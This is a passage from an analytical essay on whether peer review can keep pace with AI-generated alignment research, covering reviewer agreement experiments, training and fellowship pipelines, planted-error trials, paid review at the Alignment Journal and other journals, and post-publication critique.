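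In the larger 2021 experiment, Beygelzimer and colleagues duplicated 10% of submissions without telling the committees, and 882 of these papers were still under review when the first reviews came out. The committees disagreed on 203 of them, or 23%, against 35% expected by chance. They agreed on the other 77%, which is the figure Leike cited. About half of the papers accepted by one committee were rejected by the other. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions. Many of the other disagreements were close calls, and counting the borderline ones as agreement lowers the disagreement rate to 16%.

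The chairs accepted a duplicated paper if either committee recommended it, unless someone had found a fatal flaw. They rejected only four papers for such flaws, and in two more cases the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal. So most of the 203 splits seem to have been about how interesting or important a paper was, rather than whether it was wrong. Reviewers may therefore agree more about whether a paper is sound than about whether to accept it. But in those four cases one committee recommended a paper with a fatal flaw, and the experiment could not count flaws that both committees missed.

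Such experiments take a lot of resources to repeat, so researchers now try to estimate how much reviewers disagree from public scores. *The Review Lottery* (2026) does this for ICLR from 2017 to 2025, and tests its method on the two NeurIPS experiments. Arbuzov and colleagues' estimates for ICLR extend to the 2027 conference. In their simulations, a second set of reviewers would have accepted 56% of the papers the first set accepted in 2023, but only 47% in 2027. Choosing at random would give 32% in 2027.

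Careless reviewing does not seem to explain the decline, because scores for the same paper were no further apart in 2025 than in 2023. But fewer papers stood out, and more clustered around the acceptance threshold. Most of the further drop in 2027 came from a coarser rating scale and a fall from about four reviews per paper to three. Restoring the lost reviews would take about 50 more working years and raise the share of accepted papers that belong among the best from 58.5% to only 60.8%.

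These simulations define a paper's quality as whatever its reviewers tend to agree on, so a mistake that every reviewer made would count as quality. Cortes and Lawrence similarly point out that two committees that accepted papers according to their number of references would agree perfectly and choose badly. High agreement therefore doesn't rule out a shared blind spot or a low detection rate.

### Why alignment has less slack

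AAAI was able to triple its committee because it could recruit from more than 75,000 people who had submitted papers. Technical AI safety has about 1% as many researchers. Training programmes can add more, but if the field grows by 21% a year, it would take nearly six years to triple.

Those researchers also have different specialities. Of the 2,328 safety papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted between 2019 and mid-2026, 657 were on interpretability, which studies what happens inside a model, and 457 were on alignment training. Only 34 were on scheming and deception, and nine were on control, which aims to prevent an AI system from doing damage even if it intends to. These counts understate work on newer topics, much of which appears in preprints and blog posts. An expert in one speciality may be little better than an outsider at reviewing work in another. If the 730 researchers were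 spread evenly over ten specialities and reviewed only within their own, each group could carefully check 219 papers a year, a number the 936 agents could write in three weeks.

Researchers outside the field could help. Only about 150 of 954 safety papers from 2026 had a known connection to a dedicated safety organisation or funder, so the count of 730 probably misses many people who publish on safety. They could check training code and statistics as well as anyone, which would help most with crisp tasks. However, the big conferences are already asking many of them to review.

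For fuzzy tasks, more hours may not be enough, because two experts could each spend 20 hours on the same argument and still disagree. In that case, reviewers could read the estimated 2,190 papers but might not be able to settle whether each one is correct.

Much alignment work happens inside AI companies, where outsiders cannot see or review it. A company with 50 suitable researchers, each spending 10% of their time on reviewing, could carefully check 150 papers a year, which is about what the 936 agents produce in two weeks. If the researchers spent half their time reviewing, they could check 750, but colleagues who work on the same models with the same tools are more likely to miss the same errors.

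## Would training more reviewers help?

Training could produce more alignment reviewers or help each reviewer catch more errors. Fellowships already bring more than a hundred newcomers a year into AI safety research, and many could probably review papers within about a year. The evidence that training helps reviewers catch more errors is weaker. In a large medical trial, a short course helped reviewers find about one more of nine planted errors, and their lead over untrained reviewers had narrowed roughly six months later.

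### Routes into the field

MATS, a nonprofit fellowship programme based in Berkeley and London, teaches alignment research by having newcomers carry out a project under an experienced mentor. It grew from 31 fellows and 7 mentors in summer 2022 to 120 fellows and 100 mentors in summer 2026, and moved to three cohorts a year that autumn. Fellows work full-time for 10 to 12 weeks and meet their mentor for at least an hour a week. They can then apply for an extension of 6 to 12 months, and about 80% of recent applicants got one.

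Anthropic runs a similar fellowship. It planned a first cohort of 10 to 15 fellows for six months, and the programme now lasts four. *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* (Rumage, 2026) reports that applicants need no publications or machine learning experience. They do need strong Python skills, according to the University of Southern California's engineering school, which expects the next cohort to start in January 2027 (USC Viterbi, 2026).

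In its winter 2027 cohort, MATS offers fellows $6,400 a month, plus up to $16,000 a month for computing on technical tracks. That is up to $67,000 per fellow over the 12 weeks, before housing, meals, travel and staff. Anthropic pays fellows $3,850 a week and provides about $15,000 a month for computing, or roughly $127,000 per fellow over four months. Neither total includes the mentors' time.

Many fellows stay in the field. MATS reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni work in alignment, transparency or security, and over 40% of the fellows in Anthropic's first cohort joined the company to work on safety. Some would have entered the field anyway. MATS also surveyed its alumni in 2025, but *Where do MATS alumni go?* cautions that the 123 who replied were mostly the engaged and successful ones.

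Applicants are plentiful. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), a statistical analysis of the programme's admissions, counts about 2,200 applicants for roughly 120 places in summer 2026. Mentors are probably scarcer, and the field needs the same people as reviewers. At the minimum of an hour a week, a mentor spends 12 hours on a fellow in the main programme and perhaps 26 to 52 more in an extension. The total is about as long as three people take to check one paper carefully, at 20 hours each. A fellow who then spent 10% of an 1,800-hour year on reviewing would match the mentor's hours in about four months, or longer if the mentor gave more than the minimum.

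A hundred extra reviewers on those terms could check 300 papers a year. The 936 agents in Maier's trial could write that many in four weeks. If the reviewers worked full-time, they could check 3,000 a year, more than the whole field's estimated 2,190. But today's fellowships already contribute to the field's growth of about 21% a year, so only expanding them would add to that trend. Some fellows work on policy or biosecurity and could not review technical papers.

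### How soon can a newcomer judge a paper?

Nobody has measured how long it takes to train someone to review alignment research. Trials in other fields and the length of the fellowships suggest it could take anywhere from a few hours to more than a year, depending on what the newcomer has to judge.

Novices can learn narrow checks quickly. Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, recruited 119 junior researchers who had never reviewed a report of a clinical trial. Each took an online course, then spent at most half an hour checking one manuscript with a checklist. They spotted 86% of the items that had been reported incompletely, while the journals' own reviewers had raised 20%. They also caught 61% of the changes made to a trial's main outcome after registration, compared with 11% for the journals' reviewers.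 Those reviewers had the whole paper to assess, so this is mainly evidence for giving novices a narrow job. In alignment, a newcomer could compare an agent's description of its method, frozen before the results came in, with the code and the final claims.

Reviewing a whole machine-learning paper takes more background, but graduate students may already have it. In *A Novice-Reviewer Experiment to Address Scarcity of Qualified Reviewers in Large Conferences* (2020), Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues asked students and recent graduates, mostly from five leading American universities, to review an unpublished paper as a test. Of the 134 who handed in a review, 52 did well enough to join the reviewers for ICML 2020. Only 12% of these recruits would have met the conference's publication and reviewing requirements for volunteers.

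The recruits could consult a senior researcher and received examples and corrections, such as a reminder to write about the paper instead of its authors. Mentoring all 52 recruits took about half as much work as serving as a meta-reviewer, a senior reviewer who oversees around 20 papers. Meta-reviewers who did not know which reviewers were recruits rated the recruits' reviews 2.26 on average on a three-point scale, compared with 2.08 for other reviewers' reviews.

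The recruits had some advantages. They reviewed three papers each, compared with 5.4 for the other reviewers, and their papers matched their interests more closely. Their reviews were two-thirds longer, and the raters may have mistaken length for quality. Nobody counted the errors the recruits found. Selection may have mattered more than mentoring, since Stelmakh and colleagues kept only the best 39% of the people they tested.

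Alignment programmes could select reviewers in the same way. In the analysis of MATS admissions, information from applications explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort. A standard coding test predicted who was admitted but not how their mentors rated them. A trial review would test reviewing skill directly.

Learning to judge whether an experiment supports its conclusion, such as one about deception, probably takes longest. A reasonable guess is 9 to 15 months for someone who already knows machine learning, the length of a MATS fellowship with its extension. By then they have carried out a project and seen some of the ways it can go wrong.

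### Experts from neighbouring fields

Mathematicians, statisticians and security engineers could start reviewing sooner, because they can check parts of an alignment paper without knowing the field. For example, a statistician could have seen that Anthropic's test of instruction following was too small to reliably detect a ten-point drop.

Evidence from medicine offers some support for using specialists. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled randomised trials of ways to improve reviewing. *How to improve scientific peer review* summarises the results: adding a statistical reviewer improved the papers, but the value of training reviewers was doubtful. *Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training* notes that editors give higher ratings to reviewers with a background in statistics or epidemiology. That background takes years to acquire,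 so recruiting people who have it may be easier than teaching it.

Outside experts will be least useful for judging whether a paper's mathematics supports its claims about AI. One MATS mentor, who works on the theory of when people can justifiably trust AI systems, tells applicants that their fit is roughly their philosophical skill multiplied by their mathematical skill. A strong mathematician with no philosophical skill might struggle to see which assumptions and theorems are useful. Such a reviewer could confirm that a safety theorem follows from its assumptions without noticing that no real language model satisfies them.

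Even so, sharing the work with outsiders would give alignment researchers more time for the parts that only they can judge. If outsiders took over half of the 60 hours a careful check takes, the same alignment researchers could cover twice as many papers. Outsiders are also less likely to have the blind spots that come from training under the same few mentors.

### What reviewers miss

Experimenters can measure how many errors reviewers catch by planting errors in a paper and counting how many the reviewers report. The best-known trials took place at the BMJ, a British medical journal, between the late 1990s and the early 2000s. They are old, and clinical research has more settled methods than alignment research does.

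In 1998 Fiona Godlee and two colleagues inserted eight errors into a paper that the BMJ was about to publish and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied found two errors on average. None found more than five, and 16% found none. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports changed the number found.

In a later trial with a harder test and more reviewers, *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) planted nine major and five minor errors in each of three published papers about ways of organising medical care. About 600 BMJ reviewers took part. Their follow-up, *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability* (2008), reports that reviewers found an average of 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 of the nine major errors in the three papers.

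Reviewers most often noticed biased randomisation, a textbook flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. Over 60% of those who rejected a paper mentioned it. Reviewers were more likely to miss errors about the study's context. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* describes another planted-error study, in which 68% of reviewers did not realise that the results failed to support the conclusions. This is worrying for alignment, where agents have already produced accurate numbers and drawn the wrong conclusion from them.

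Reviewers may also check positive results less carefully. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises a randomised trial in which Emerson and colleagues gave 210 reviewers one of two versions of a paper that differed only in whether the treatment worked. Reviewers found more errors in the version where the treatment made no difference, and they rated the methods higher in the positive version, though the methods were identical. An agent that searches for a successful alignment method will mostly submit positive results, so reviewers may be less critical of its work.

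These detection rates of 25% to 33% probably understate what a careful alignment review could achieve. The BMJ's reviewers typically spent about two hours on a paper, had only the text, were unpaid, and knew the papers were part of a study. Schroter and colleagues add that some may have stopped looking once they had found enough to condemn the paper. Someone with 20 hours, the code and the transcripts should find more, but no comparable trial has measured how much more.

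### What training changed

Schroter and colleagues randomly assigned their reviewers to three groups. One attended a full-day workshop on what editors want and how to appraise a clinical trial, another received the same material to study at home, and the third had no training. Before the training, all the reviewers had reviewed one of the doctored papers, and the groups had performed similarly. The table shows the average number of major errors, out of nine, that each group found afterwards.

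| Group | Two to three months after training | About six months later |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 2.13 | 2.71 |
| Workshop | 2.96 | 3.18 |
| Home study | 3.14 | 3.37 |

The trained groups' lead in the last column was no longer statistically significant after adjustment. The gap shrank because the untrained reviewers did better on the final paper, perhaps through practice or because its errors were easier to find. The trained reviewers had not got worse. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a 2023 review of ten trials, gives averages of 3.25 for trained reviewers and 2.7 for untrained ones, which appear to be these later results. Cochrane considers the difference a possible slight improvement, with low certainty. It found that training had little or no effect on how editors and others rated the reviews.

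Training had a larger effect on verdicts. Two to three months afterwards, 92% of the home-study group recommended rejecting the paper, compared with 76% of the untrained group. On the final paper, the figures were 91% and 74%. Rejection was correct because each paper had nine major errors, but the trial included no sound papers, so the trained reviewers may simply have become harsher.

Chauvin and colleagues did measure this side effect, and it was substantial. Their novices wrongly flagged 39% of the items that were complete, compared with 23% for the journals' reviewers.

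More recent courses are longer, but their evaluations are weaker. Rohmann, Wülk and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of the researcher-led “Peerspectives” peer review training course on review quality*, followed 78 doctoral students through an 18-week course. The students had 12 hours of lectures and 12 hours of workshops, and reviewed real BMJ submissions with a mentor. Editors who did not know when each review was written rated those from after the course 0.36 points higher on a five-point scale, slightly less than the 0.4 points that Schroter and colleagues had set as the smallest difference that would matter to an editor. After the course, 6% of the students' reviews earned the top mark, compared with 30% of those by the journal's regular reviewers.

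Rohmann and colleagues had no control group, so some of the gain may have come from the students' other work. Lyons-Warren, Aamodt and colleagues (2024) gave 55 trainees two mentored reviews each in *A structured, journal-led peer-review mentoring program enhances peer review training*, also without a control group. Neither study tested whether participants caught planted errors. Longer training may well work better than a one-day workshop, but no one has shown that it raises the detection rate.

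### Would full-time reviewers lose their skill?

Hiring people only to review would produce the most checking per person. The main objection is that good reviewers know how experiments go wrong because they run experiments. After a few years without running any, they might recognise only older kinds of mistakes, especially as AI systems change every few months.

There is little evidence on this. *Why training and specialization is needed for peer review* cites a decline in reviewers' performance over time, but that work did not compare full-time reviewers with active researchers. Before the course, Rohmann's students who had done more reviews did not write better ones, although most had done none and the rest typically only two. Practice alone doesn't seem to make someone a good reviewer. But a full-time reviewer of AI research would see far more of the agents' errors than a researcher who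 reviews occasionally, and could learn from them if someone later established which of the reviewer's verdicts were right.

Even a small loss of skill would matter. In the break-even model's worked example, a fall in the detection rate from 50% to 44% would cancel the benefit of halving the cost of a review. Rotating people between research and reviewing would therefore be safer than creating a separate profession, at least until someone tests whether the skill lasts.

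Rotation still takes hours away from research. If the reviewers' own research is especially valuable, so that the loss per output reviewed is 2 units instead of 1, break-even soundness rises from 58% to 63%. This loss should shrink as agents take over more of the research that people would otherwise have done. It is also smaller for newcomers and outsiders than for the field's few senior researchers, who also have to do the mentoring.

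### Effect on break-even soundness

Training more reviewers mainly increases how much work can be reviewed, which affects break-even soundness only through overheads. Training can make a less reliable AI researcher worth using only if it helps reviewers catch a larger share of flawed work without wrongly rejecting too much more sound work.

The next table applies the break-even formula to the trial results, using the earlier values for the benefit of sound work, the harm from flawed work and the cost of review. The BMJ rows assume that reviewers wrongly reject 10% of sound work, with or without training. The checklist row uses the false-alarm rate that Chauvin and colleagues measured.

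| Measure of detection | Detection rate, untrained and trained | Break-even soundness, untrained and trained |
|---|---|---|
| Major errors found, two to three months after BMJ training | 0.24, 0.34 | 0.67, 0.64 |
| Major errors found, about six months later | 0.30, 0.36 | 0.65, 0.63 |
| Flawed papers rejected, home-study group | 0.76, 0.92 | 0.42, 0.25 |
| Incomplete items flagged, novices with a checklist | 0.20, 0.86 | 0.72, 0.43 |

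The first two rows are the better guide for an AI-written paper with one serious flaw, since a reviewer who misses that flaw has no other reason to reject the paper. They suggest that a short course lowers the threshold by only two or three percentage points. The row on rejected papers applies to work with nine major errors, and its estimate for trained reviewers is too optimistic if they also rejected sound papers more often. The checklist produced the largest change, but it helped novices notice missing information, which is much easier than noticing a wrong inference.

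All these trials depend on someone knowing the right answer, so they measure performance on crisp tasks. No trial has shown that training helps with fuzzy tasks, where experts would first have to agree on what counts as an error.

A fellowship could run a better test on its own newcomers. It could train half of them, then have all of them review one sound alignment paper and one containing a real mistake by an AI agent, and repeat the reviews with new papers six months later. With 120 fellows and 20 hours per review, each round would take 4,800 hours, about the time needed to check 80 papers carefully.

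## Does paying and crediting reviewers help?

Peer reviewers usually get no money and little public credit, so a journal that offers both might persuade them to review more papers and do so more carefully. In trials at two journals, paid reviewers were more likely to deliver a review and took less time. The difference was small at one journal and large at the other. Neither trial tested whether paid reviewers catch more errors. The main attempt to pay reviewers in alignment is the Alignment Journal, which opened to all submissions in October 2026 and is too new to have results.

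### What the founders want to fix

In their first announcement, in early 2026, the founders of the Alignment Journal called peer review a public good that is in short supply because individual reviewers get too little out of it. They see different faults in each of the places where alignment researchers now publish:

- Traditional journals are slow, expensive and conservative, and their editors often don't know the alignment literature.
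- Machine-learning conferences are faster, but they favour short-term gains in capability, and their reviewers are rushed and poorly motivated.
- Workshops take some good alignment papers but filter out few weak ones, and a workshop paper does little for its author's career.
- Online forums publish at once, but only the most popular posts get deep expert review.

A journal can also recruit reviewers from any field, not only from among its authors.

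### How the journal pays reviewers

The Alignment Journal proposed paying roughly $500 to $2,000 per review, and its founders offered this scale as a starting point:

- $100, plus $20 for each page of the paper, leaving out appendices
- double that amount if the review is excellent
- $100 for each week the review arrives before a four-week deadline
- $300 for writing a summary that the journal publishes with the paper

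A 20-page paper has a base fee of $500, and a standard review that arrives within three weeks earns $600. An excellent review earns $1,000, plus $200 if it arrives within two weeks and $300 if the reviewer also writes the summary, for a total of up to $1,500. A reviewer who needs two more weeks to turn a standard review into an excellent one earns more by taking them, because the delay costs $200 and the better review earns an extra $500.

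These rates are generous for a quick reading but low for a careful check. A reviewer who spends three hours on the $600 review earns $200 an hour, while one who spends 20 hours earns $30. Anthropic paid the researchers in its August study $150 an hour. The bonus for excellence therefore has to be what keeps reviewers from stopping early. The editor, and possibly the authors and other reviewers, would decide which reviews deserve it. They can recognise a detailed report, but they can't mark a reviewer down for missing an error that none of them noticed either.

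The founders consider an average of about $3,000 per paper reasonable for review, since a typical research paper in the United States costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce. That comparison doesn't hold for AI-generated work. The 1,601 methods in Anthropic's August study cost about $6 each in agent time, so a $3,000 review would cost 500 times as much as the method. At that rate, reviewing the roughly 4,000 papers a year that Maier's 936 agents could write would cost $12 million a year.

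### How it credits them

Each accepted paper appears with two abstracts, one by its authors and one by a reviewer. The reviewer's abstract describes the paper's strengths, weaknesses and relation to earlier work, and suggests who would benefit from reading it. The founders argue that confidential review wastes most of an expert's effort, because readers learn only that the paper was accepted. Fully public review avoids this, but they think it makes authors and reviewers more combative and leaves readers with a rambling discussion.

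The founders tried such summaries at an earlier conference. One paper there, by Aryeh Brill, presented a mathematical model of how general abilities emerge as AI systems grow. The reviewer, Rif A. Saurous, pointed out that nothing in the model learns, that it leaves out training dynamics and the supply of data, and that its practical implications are unclear. Judging how far a theoretical result applies to real systems is a fuzzy task, and a published summary saves later readers from starting from scratch.

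However, rejected papers get no summary, and authors who object to their summary can withdraw the paper. The journal requires every submission to be publicly available as a preprint, so a flawed paper could stay online while the reviews that explain its flaws remain private. The founders tentatively plan to let reviewers post their own comments, but not to require it.

The journal keeps reviewers anonymous until it accepts a paper, then publishes their names by default. This protects junior researchers while they criticise senior ones, and gives reviewers a reason to take care over what they approve. Naming reviewers only on accepted papers could also make them too strict, since they would be named for approving a flawed paper but not for unfairly getting a good one rejected. The founders acknowledge that unfair reviewers could escape notice. There is little reason to expect names alone to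 help reviewers find more errors, since signing reviews made no difference in the BMJ's 1998 trial.

### How it finds them

The journal lists papers under review on its website, and any researcher can volunteer to review one or suggest someone else. The founders expect volunteers to write better reviews because they are interested in the paper. Editors still assess each volunteer's expertise, and they will typically invite no more than one reviewer the authors suggested. *SciPost Physics*, a successful newer journal, also invites reports from anyone.

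The editors are also experimenting with language models that recommend reviewers, and they plan to add data from publication databases. This could help them find a statistician or game theorist who is unknown in alignment and may not share the field's blind spots. Self-nomination may instead favor alignment researchers, because they are most of the people who follow a journal's list of alignment papers.

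### The ODYSSEY trial and the first submissions

The founders tested payment and reviewer summaries on the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 conference in the ILIAD series, which focuses on mathematical approaches to alignment. They offered $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one and another $100 for the summary. Reviewing a paper cost about $850, based on an average of 2.5 reviews at $300 each, plus the summary.

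The first reports came in promptly, but reviewers were slower to respond to authors after the conference. The founders could not tell whether reviewers had lost interest because the fee did not depend on the later discussion, or had hurried earlier only because of the conference deadline. There was very little conflict between authors and reviewers over the summaries, though the founders had expected it. The trial had no unpaid group for comparison, and when the founders described it, they had not yet paid the reviewers or asked what they thought of the scheme.

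In October 2026, the homepage of the Alignment Journal listed four papers under review and no published ones. Reviewers had filled three of the nine reviewer places, and two of the papers had no reviewer. The journal had only just opened to everyone, so the other places may have been empty because few people had heard of it. The journal promised payment and a bonus for early reviews, but its homepage did not give the rates.

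Another new journal that pays its reviewers has had more trouble finding authors than reviewers. Times Higher Education's *Can journals that pay peer reviewers succeed?* (2026) describes Advances.in, a publisher whose psychology journal pays $100 per review. In four years it attracted more than 500 registered reviewers but published only 50 papers. Its founder, Jonas Kunst, says that researchers without tenure hesitate to publish in a journal their colleagues don't know. Authors in the Alignment Journal take the same risk, since they cannot publish the same work elsewhere. But the journal plans to charge them nothing, whereas Advances.in charges £1,950 per accepted paper. Donors are covering the Alignment Journal's first year.

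### What the journal leaves out

Much of what AI agents now produce would not qualify for review at the Alignment Journal. The journal is for claims that would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared, such as a theorem, a protocol with a proven guarantee, or a conceptual argument "precise enough to be wrong". The four papers on its homepage are of this kind. One works out when a panel of AI reviewers can safely approve an agent's actions even though each may be misaligned.

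Editors reject a paper without review if it mainly presents a benchmark, a dataset, or a training technique whose chief merit is its score. They also turn away most reports of what researchers found inside a single model, unless the paper makes a formal claim about what such findings can establish. These rules would exclude the training methods from Anthropic's August study and probably most of the 936 agents' studies. But the journal welcomes refutations of published results and rigorous studies of misalignment in frontier systems, so it might accept a paper in which an agent shows why a well-known safety method fails.

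This division of labour is defensible, since benchmarks can rank training methods but not theorems. But many experiments on single models also need expert interpretation, which would have to come from somewhere else.

The Unjournal pays experts to evaluate research that is already public, mostly in economics and social science, and publishes their evaluations with numerical ratings. In its *Team Discussion* (2026), it asked its team whether to cover more technical AI safety without duplicating the Alignment Journal. Its *Response Synthesis* (2026) reports nine replies and a broad reluctance to expand into the subject. One member was "very much opposed to trying to compete on this", and another doubted that there was a useful niche alongside the Alignment Journal and the conferences.

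Two of the team's ideas for faster evaluation would suit AI-generated papers. The Unjournal could book reviewers' time before choosing papers, so that someone was ready when an important one appeared. It could also ask a reviewer to spend one hour checking the single claim that matters most. At $150 an hour, one check on each of 4,000 papers would cost $600,000, a twentieth of the cost of full reviews at $3,000 per paper. But the reviewer would miss errors outside the chosen claim, and someone would have to choose that claim well.

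### What payment did at other journals

The best evidence comes from a trial at the medical journal *Critical Care Medicine*. In *Effect of Monetary Incentives on Peer Review Acceptance and Completion* (2025), Cotton, Alam and colleagues alternated between two-week periods in which invitations offered $250 for a completed review and periods in which they offered no payment. The trial ran from September 2023 to March 2024 and covered 715 invitations. The offer raised the share of invitations that led to a review from 42% to 50%, and reviews arrived about a day sooner. Slightly more people accepted the invitation when it offered payment, but that difference could have been due to chance.

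*Biology Open* changed much more than the fee. Its Fast & Fair scheme signs up reviewers in advance and pays them £220 (about $290) per manuscript, but only if the review is good enough and on time. Research Information's *Biology Open paid peer review model cuts times to five working days* compares manuscripts submitted in 2025 under this scheme with those under ordinary review. The table shows its results alongside those of the medical trial.

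| Outcome | *Critical Care Medicine*, unpaid | *Critical Care Medicine*, paid | *Biology Open*, unpaid | *Biology Open*, paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invitations accepted | 48% | 53% | 23% | 67% |
| Invitations that led to a review | 42% | 50% | 20% | 66% |
| Typical time | 12 days to a review | 11 days to a review | 37.7 working days to a decision | 5.5 working days to a decision |
| Editors' ratings of reviews | 75 out of 100 | 75 out of 100 | More low scores | Fewer low scores |

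The fees were similar, so money alone probably doesn't explain the larger effect at *Biology Open*. Its reviewers had already agreed to the work and the deadline, while those at *Critical Care Medicine* got unexpected invitations. But *Biology Open* did not assign manuscripts at random. Gorelick (2026) explains in *Biology Open 2025* that some manuscripts went through ordinary review because no contracted reviewer had the right expertise. It may have been harder to find reviewers for those manuscripts under any system.

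Selection is unlikely to account for all the gain in speed. Gorelick, the journal's editor-in-chief, reports that the median time to a first decision across all reviewed papers fell from 39 days in 2024 to 8 in 2025. If the scheme had only taken papers that were easy to review, the overall median would have changed little.

Neither journal measured how many errors its reviewers caught. Editors at *Critical Care Medicine* scored reviews on a scale described in *Effect of incentives on peer review completion* (Maslove and Cotton, 2025). A score in the 70s meant the comments helped the editor reach a decision, which they can do even if the reviewer missed the most important flaw. Handling editors at *Biology Open* also rated reviews by how useful they were for decisions. Acceptance rates at *Biology Open* were almost the same with and without payment, at 59% and 61%, so payment does not seem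 to have made reviewers much harsher or more lenient.

Payment can be an expensive way to get a few more reviews. For every 100 invitations that offered payment, *Critical Care Medicine* paid for about 50 reviews, roughly eight more than it would have received without paying, at a cost of about $1,600 per extra review. It could have got the same number of reviews by sending more unpaid invitations. Cotton and colleagues estimate in *Monetary Incentives for Peer Review at a Medical Journal* that paying for every review would cost the journal nearly $150,000 a year.

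Setting up a scheme costs money too. EASE's *A step towards feasible payments for reviewers?* (2025) puts the cost of *Biology Open*'s pilot at £50,000 to £60,000, of which reviewers received £16,820. Most of the rest went on staff, software and legal fees for the contracts. The pilot covered about 20 manuscripts, so it cost at least £2,500 per manuscript, though some of those expenses would not recur. In *Fast & Fair peer review* (2025), Gorelick and Clark found that paying reviewers per manuscript was more cost-effective than keeping them on a retainer.

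An alignment journal could copy the contracts and deadlines, but it might find few reviewers to sign up in a speciality as small as AI control. A deadline of a few days would also leave reviewers little time to rerun an experiment or fit 20 hours of checking around a full-time job.

### What could go wrong

The founders of the Alignment Journal expect people to respond to the incentives in unintended ways. Because the fee rises with a paper's length, an editor with a tight budget might favour short papers. The founders think this may be reasonable, since long papers take more of a reviewer's time. Reviewers might also argue with editors over their bonuses, or suspect that favourable reviews earn more. The journal lets reviewers use language models freely, so a reviewer could produce a long, polished report without thinking much about the paper.

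Conflicts of interest are harder to avoid in a field where many people know one another. An editor could award bonuses too easily to friends, and outsiders might see the scheme as a way for researchers to pocket charitable money. Having a second editor rate a sample of reviews without knowing who wrote them would limit favouritism but take more expert time.

Some of the most useful reviewers are not allowed to accept payment, including most staff at government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US national laboratories, and foreign graduate students on education visas. The journal plans to let them direct their fee to a charity, which its founders admit is a much weaker incentive. Public credit may matter more to these reviewers, since they can still sign a published summary.

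The founders plan to adjust or drop the payments depending on how quickly reviews arrive, how much editors agree about the reviews' quality, and how satisfied authors are. All three measures could improve without reviewers catching any more errors.

### Effect on break-even soundness

The clearest effect of payment is more reviews, at least for the journal that pays. If payment persuaded alignment researchers to double their reviewing time from 5% to 10%, they could carefully check about 2,190 papers a year instead of 1,095. At $3,000 per paper, this would cost about $6.6 million, or $6,000 for each additional paper, because the journals would also be paying for reviews they used to get free. The trials do not show that payment can increase researchers' total reviewing time, because they counted replies to one journal's invitations, and a reviewer who accepts a paid request may turn down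 an unpaid one elsewhere. Payment is more likely to increase the total number of reviews when it attracts experts from other fields.

Faster review can make sound work more valuable, since a result about current models loses relevance as new ones replace them. In the worked example, if faster review raised the value of a sound accepted result from 10 units to 11, break-even soundness would fall from 58% to 55%. Published summaries could reduce the harm from accepted papers that are flawed, by warning readers not to rely too heavily on those papers. If the summaries cut that loss from 20 units to 15, break-even soundness would fall to 52%. Nobody has measured either effect.

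Paying reviewers also raises the cost of review for the funder. If payment doubled that cost from 1 unit to 2, break-even soundness would rise to 63%, and reviewers would have to catch 62% of flawed papers instead of 50% to bring it back to 58%. To test whether its fees improve detection that much, the Alignment Journal could give paid and unpaid reviewers the same papers, including some with errors its editors already know about.

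## Does open publication bring scrutiny?

Publishing AI-generated research lets anyone look for errors that the assigned reviewers missed. But most papers attract no public criticism, and most of the criticism goes to prominent ones. Outsiders have been most effective when they could run a paper's code or when a company let them see confidential material.

The case for openness rests partly on the limits of assigned reviewers. *Inaccuracy in the Scientific Record and Open Postpublication Critique* calls it unrealistic to expect reviewers and editors to have the breadth of knowledge and the time to remove every error. A reader who once made the same mistake might spot it immediately. If a hundred casual readers each have an independent 2% chance of noticing a flaw, there is an 87% chance that at least one of them will, compared with only 10% for five readers. The argument therefore depends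 on how many people read a paper closely and whether anyone acts on their objections.

### How many papers draw criticism

Carneiro, da Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Characterization of Comments About bioRxiv and medRxiv Preprints*, examined the 52,736 preprints posted to two large biomedical servers in 2020. After an average of 7.5 months, 7.3% had received a comment, and half of the sampled comments were no longer than 43 words. Of 1,125 comments by outsiders on a preprint's content, 62% contained a criticism, correction or suggestion, but only 8.7% questioned a conclusion. Fewer than 1% of the preprints had a comment questioning a conclusion, even though the pandemic had drawn unusual attention to preprints that year.

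Journals publish little criticism of their own papers. Hardwicke, Thibault and colleagues (2022), in *Post-publication critique at top-ranked journals across scientific disciplines*, found that 37% of 330 leading journals had no way to submit a critique. At the others, 1.9% of a random sample of 2,066 articles had a published critique. The figure was 13% in clinical medicine and zero in 15 of the 22 disciplines. These counts omit criticism on social media and on PubPeer, a website where anyone can comment on published papers.

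Readers concentrate on well-known work. *In science "there is no bad publicity"* (2012) found that papers criticised in published comments tend to have a high scientific impact. Focusing on influential papers is sensible when attention is limited, because their errors do more harm. But if AI agents write thousands of alignment papers a year, most of those papers will have few readers.

Organised reviewing gets better results than waiting for volunteers. In Carneiro and colleagues' sample, the 75 comments from organised efforts had a median length of 426 words, and 74 of them contained a criticism, correction or suggestion. Most of these comments came from a single immunology project. The journal eLife publishes its reviewers' reports alongside each preprint it reviews, so readers can see the objections, but it still has to find the reviewers.

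### Alignment forums

Much alignment research appears on LessWrong, a public discussion site, and the Alignment Forum, a smaller companion site for researchers. The evidence about how closely people read it is mostly users' impressions. A commenter on *Review AI alignment posts* thought that comments on the two sites rarely engaged well with details, and that typical commenters did not know enough machine learning to judge a technical paper.

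Users can also vote on posts, but votes don't show whether anyone has checked the work, because an expert who has verified a result and a newcomer who enjoyed the prose can both upvote it. In *zroe1's Shortform*, the LessWrong user zroe1 described working with a safety paper that had a score of over 100 and finding it "mostly false". According to zroe1, the paper's statistics looked good only because of a very specific evaluation set-up. Readers can't check this claim because zroe1 declined to name the paper.

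zroe1 estimates that a junior researcher needs 10 to 25 hours to find out how solid a paper's results are, and that a small team could do this work for about $200,000 a year. With three people working 1,800 hours each, the team could test 216 to 540 papers a year, while the 936 agents in Maier's trial could write about 4,000.

### What happens after someone objects

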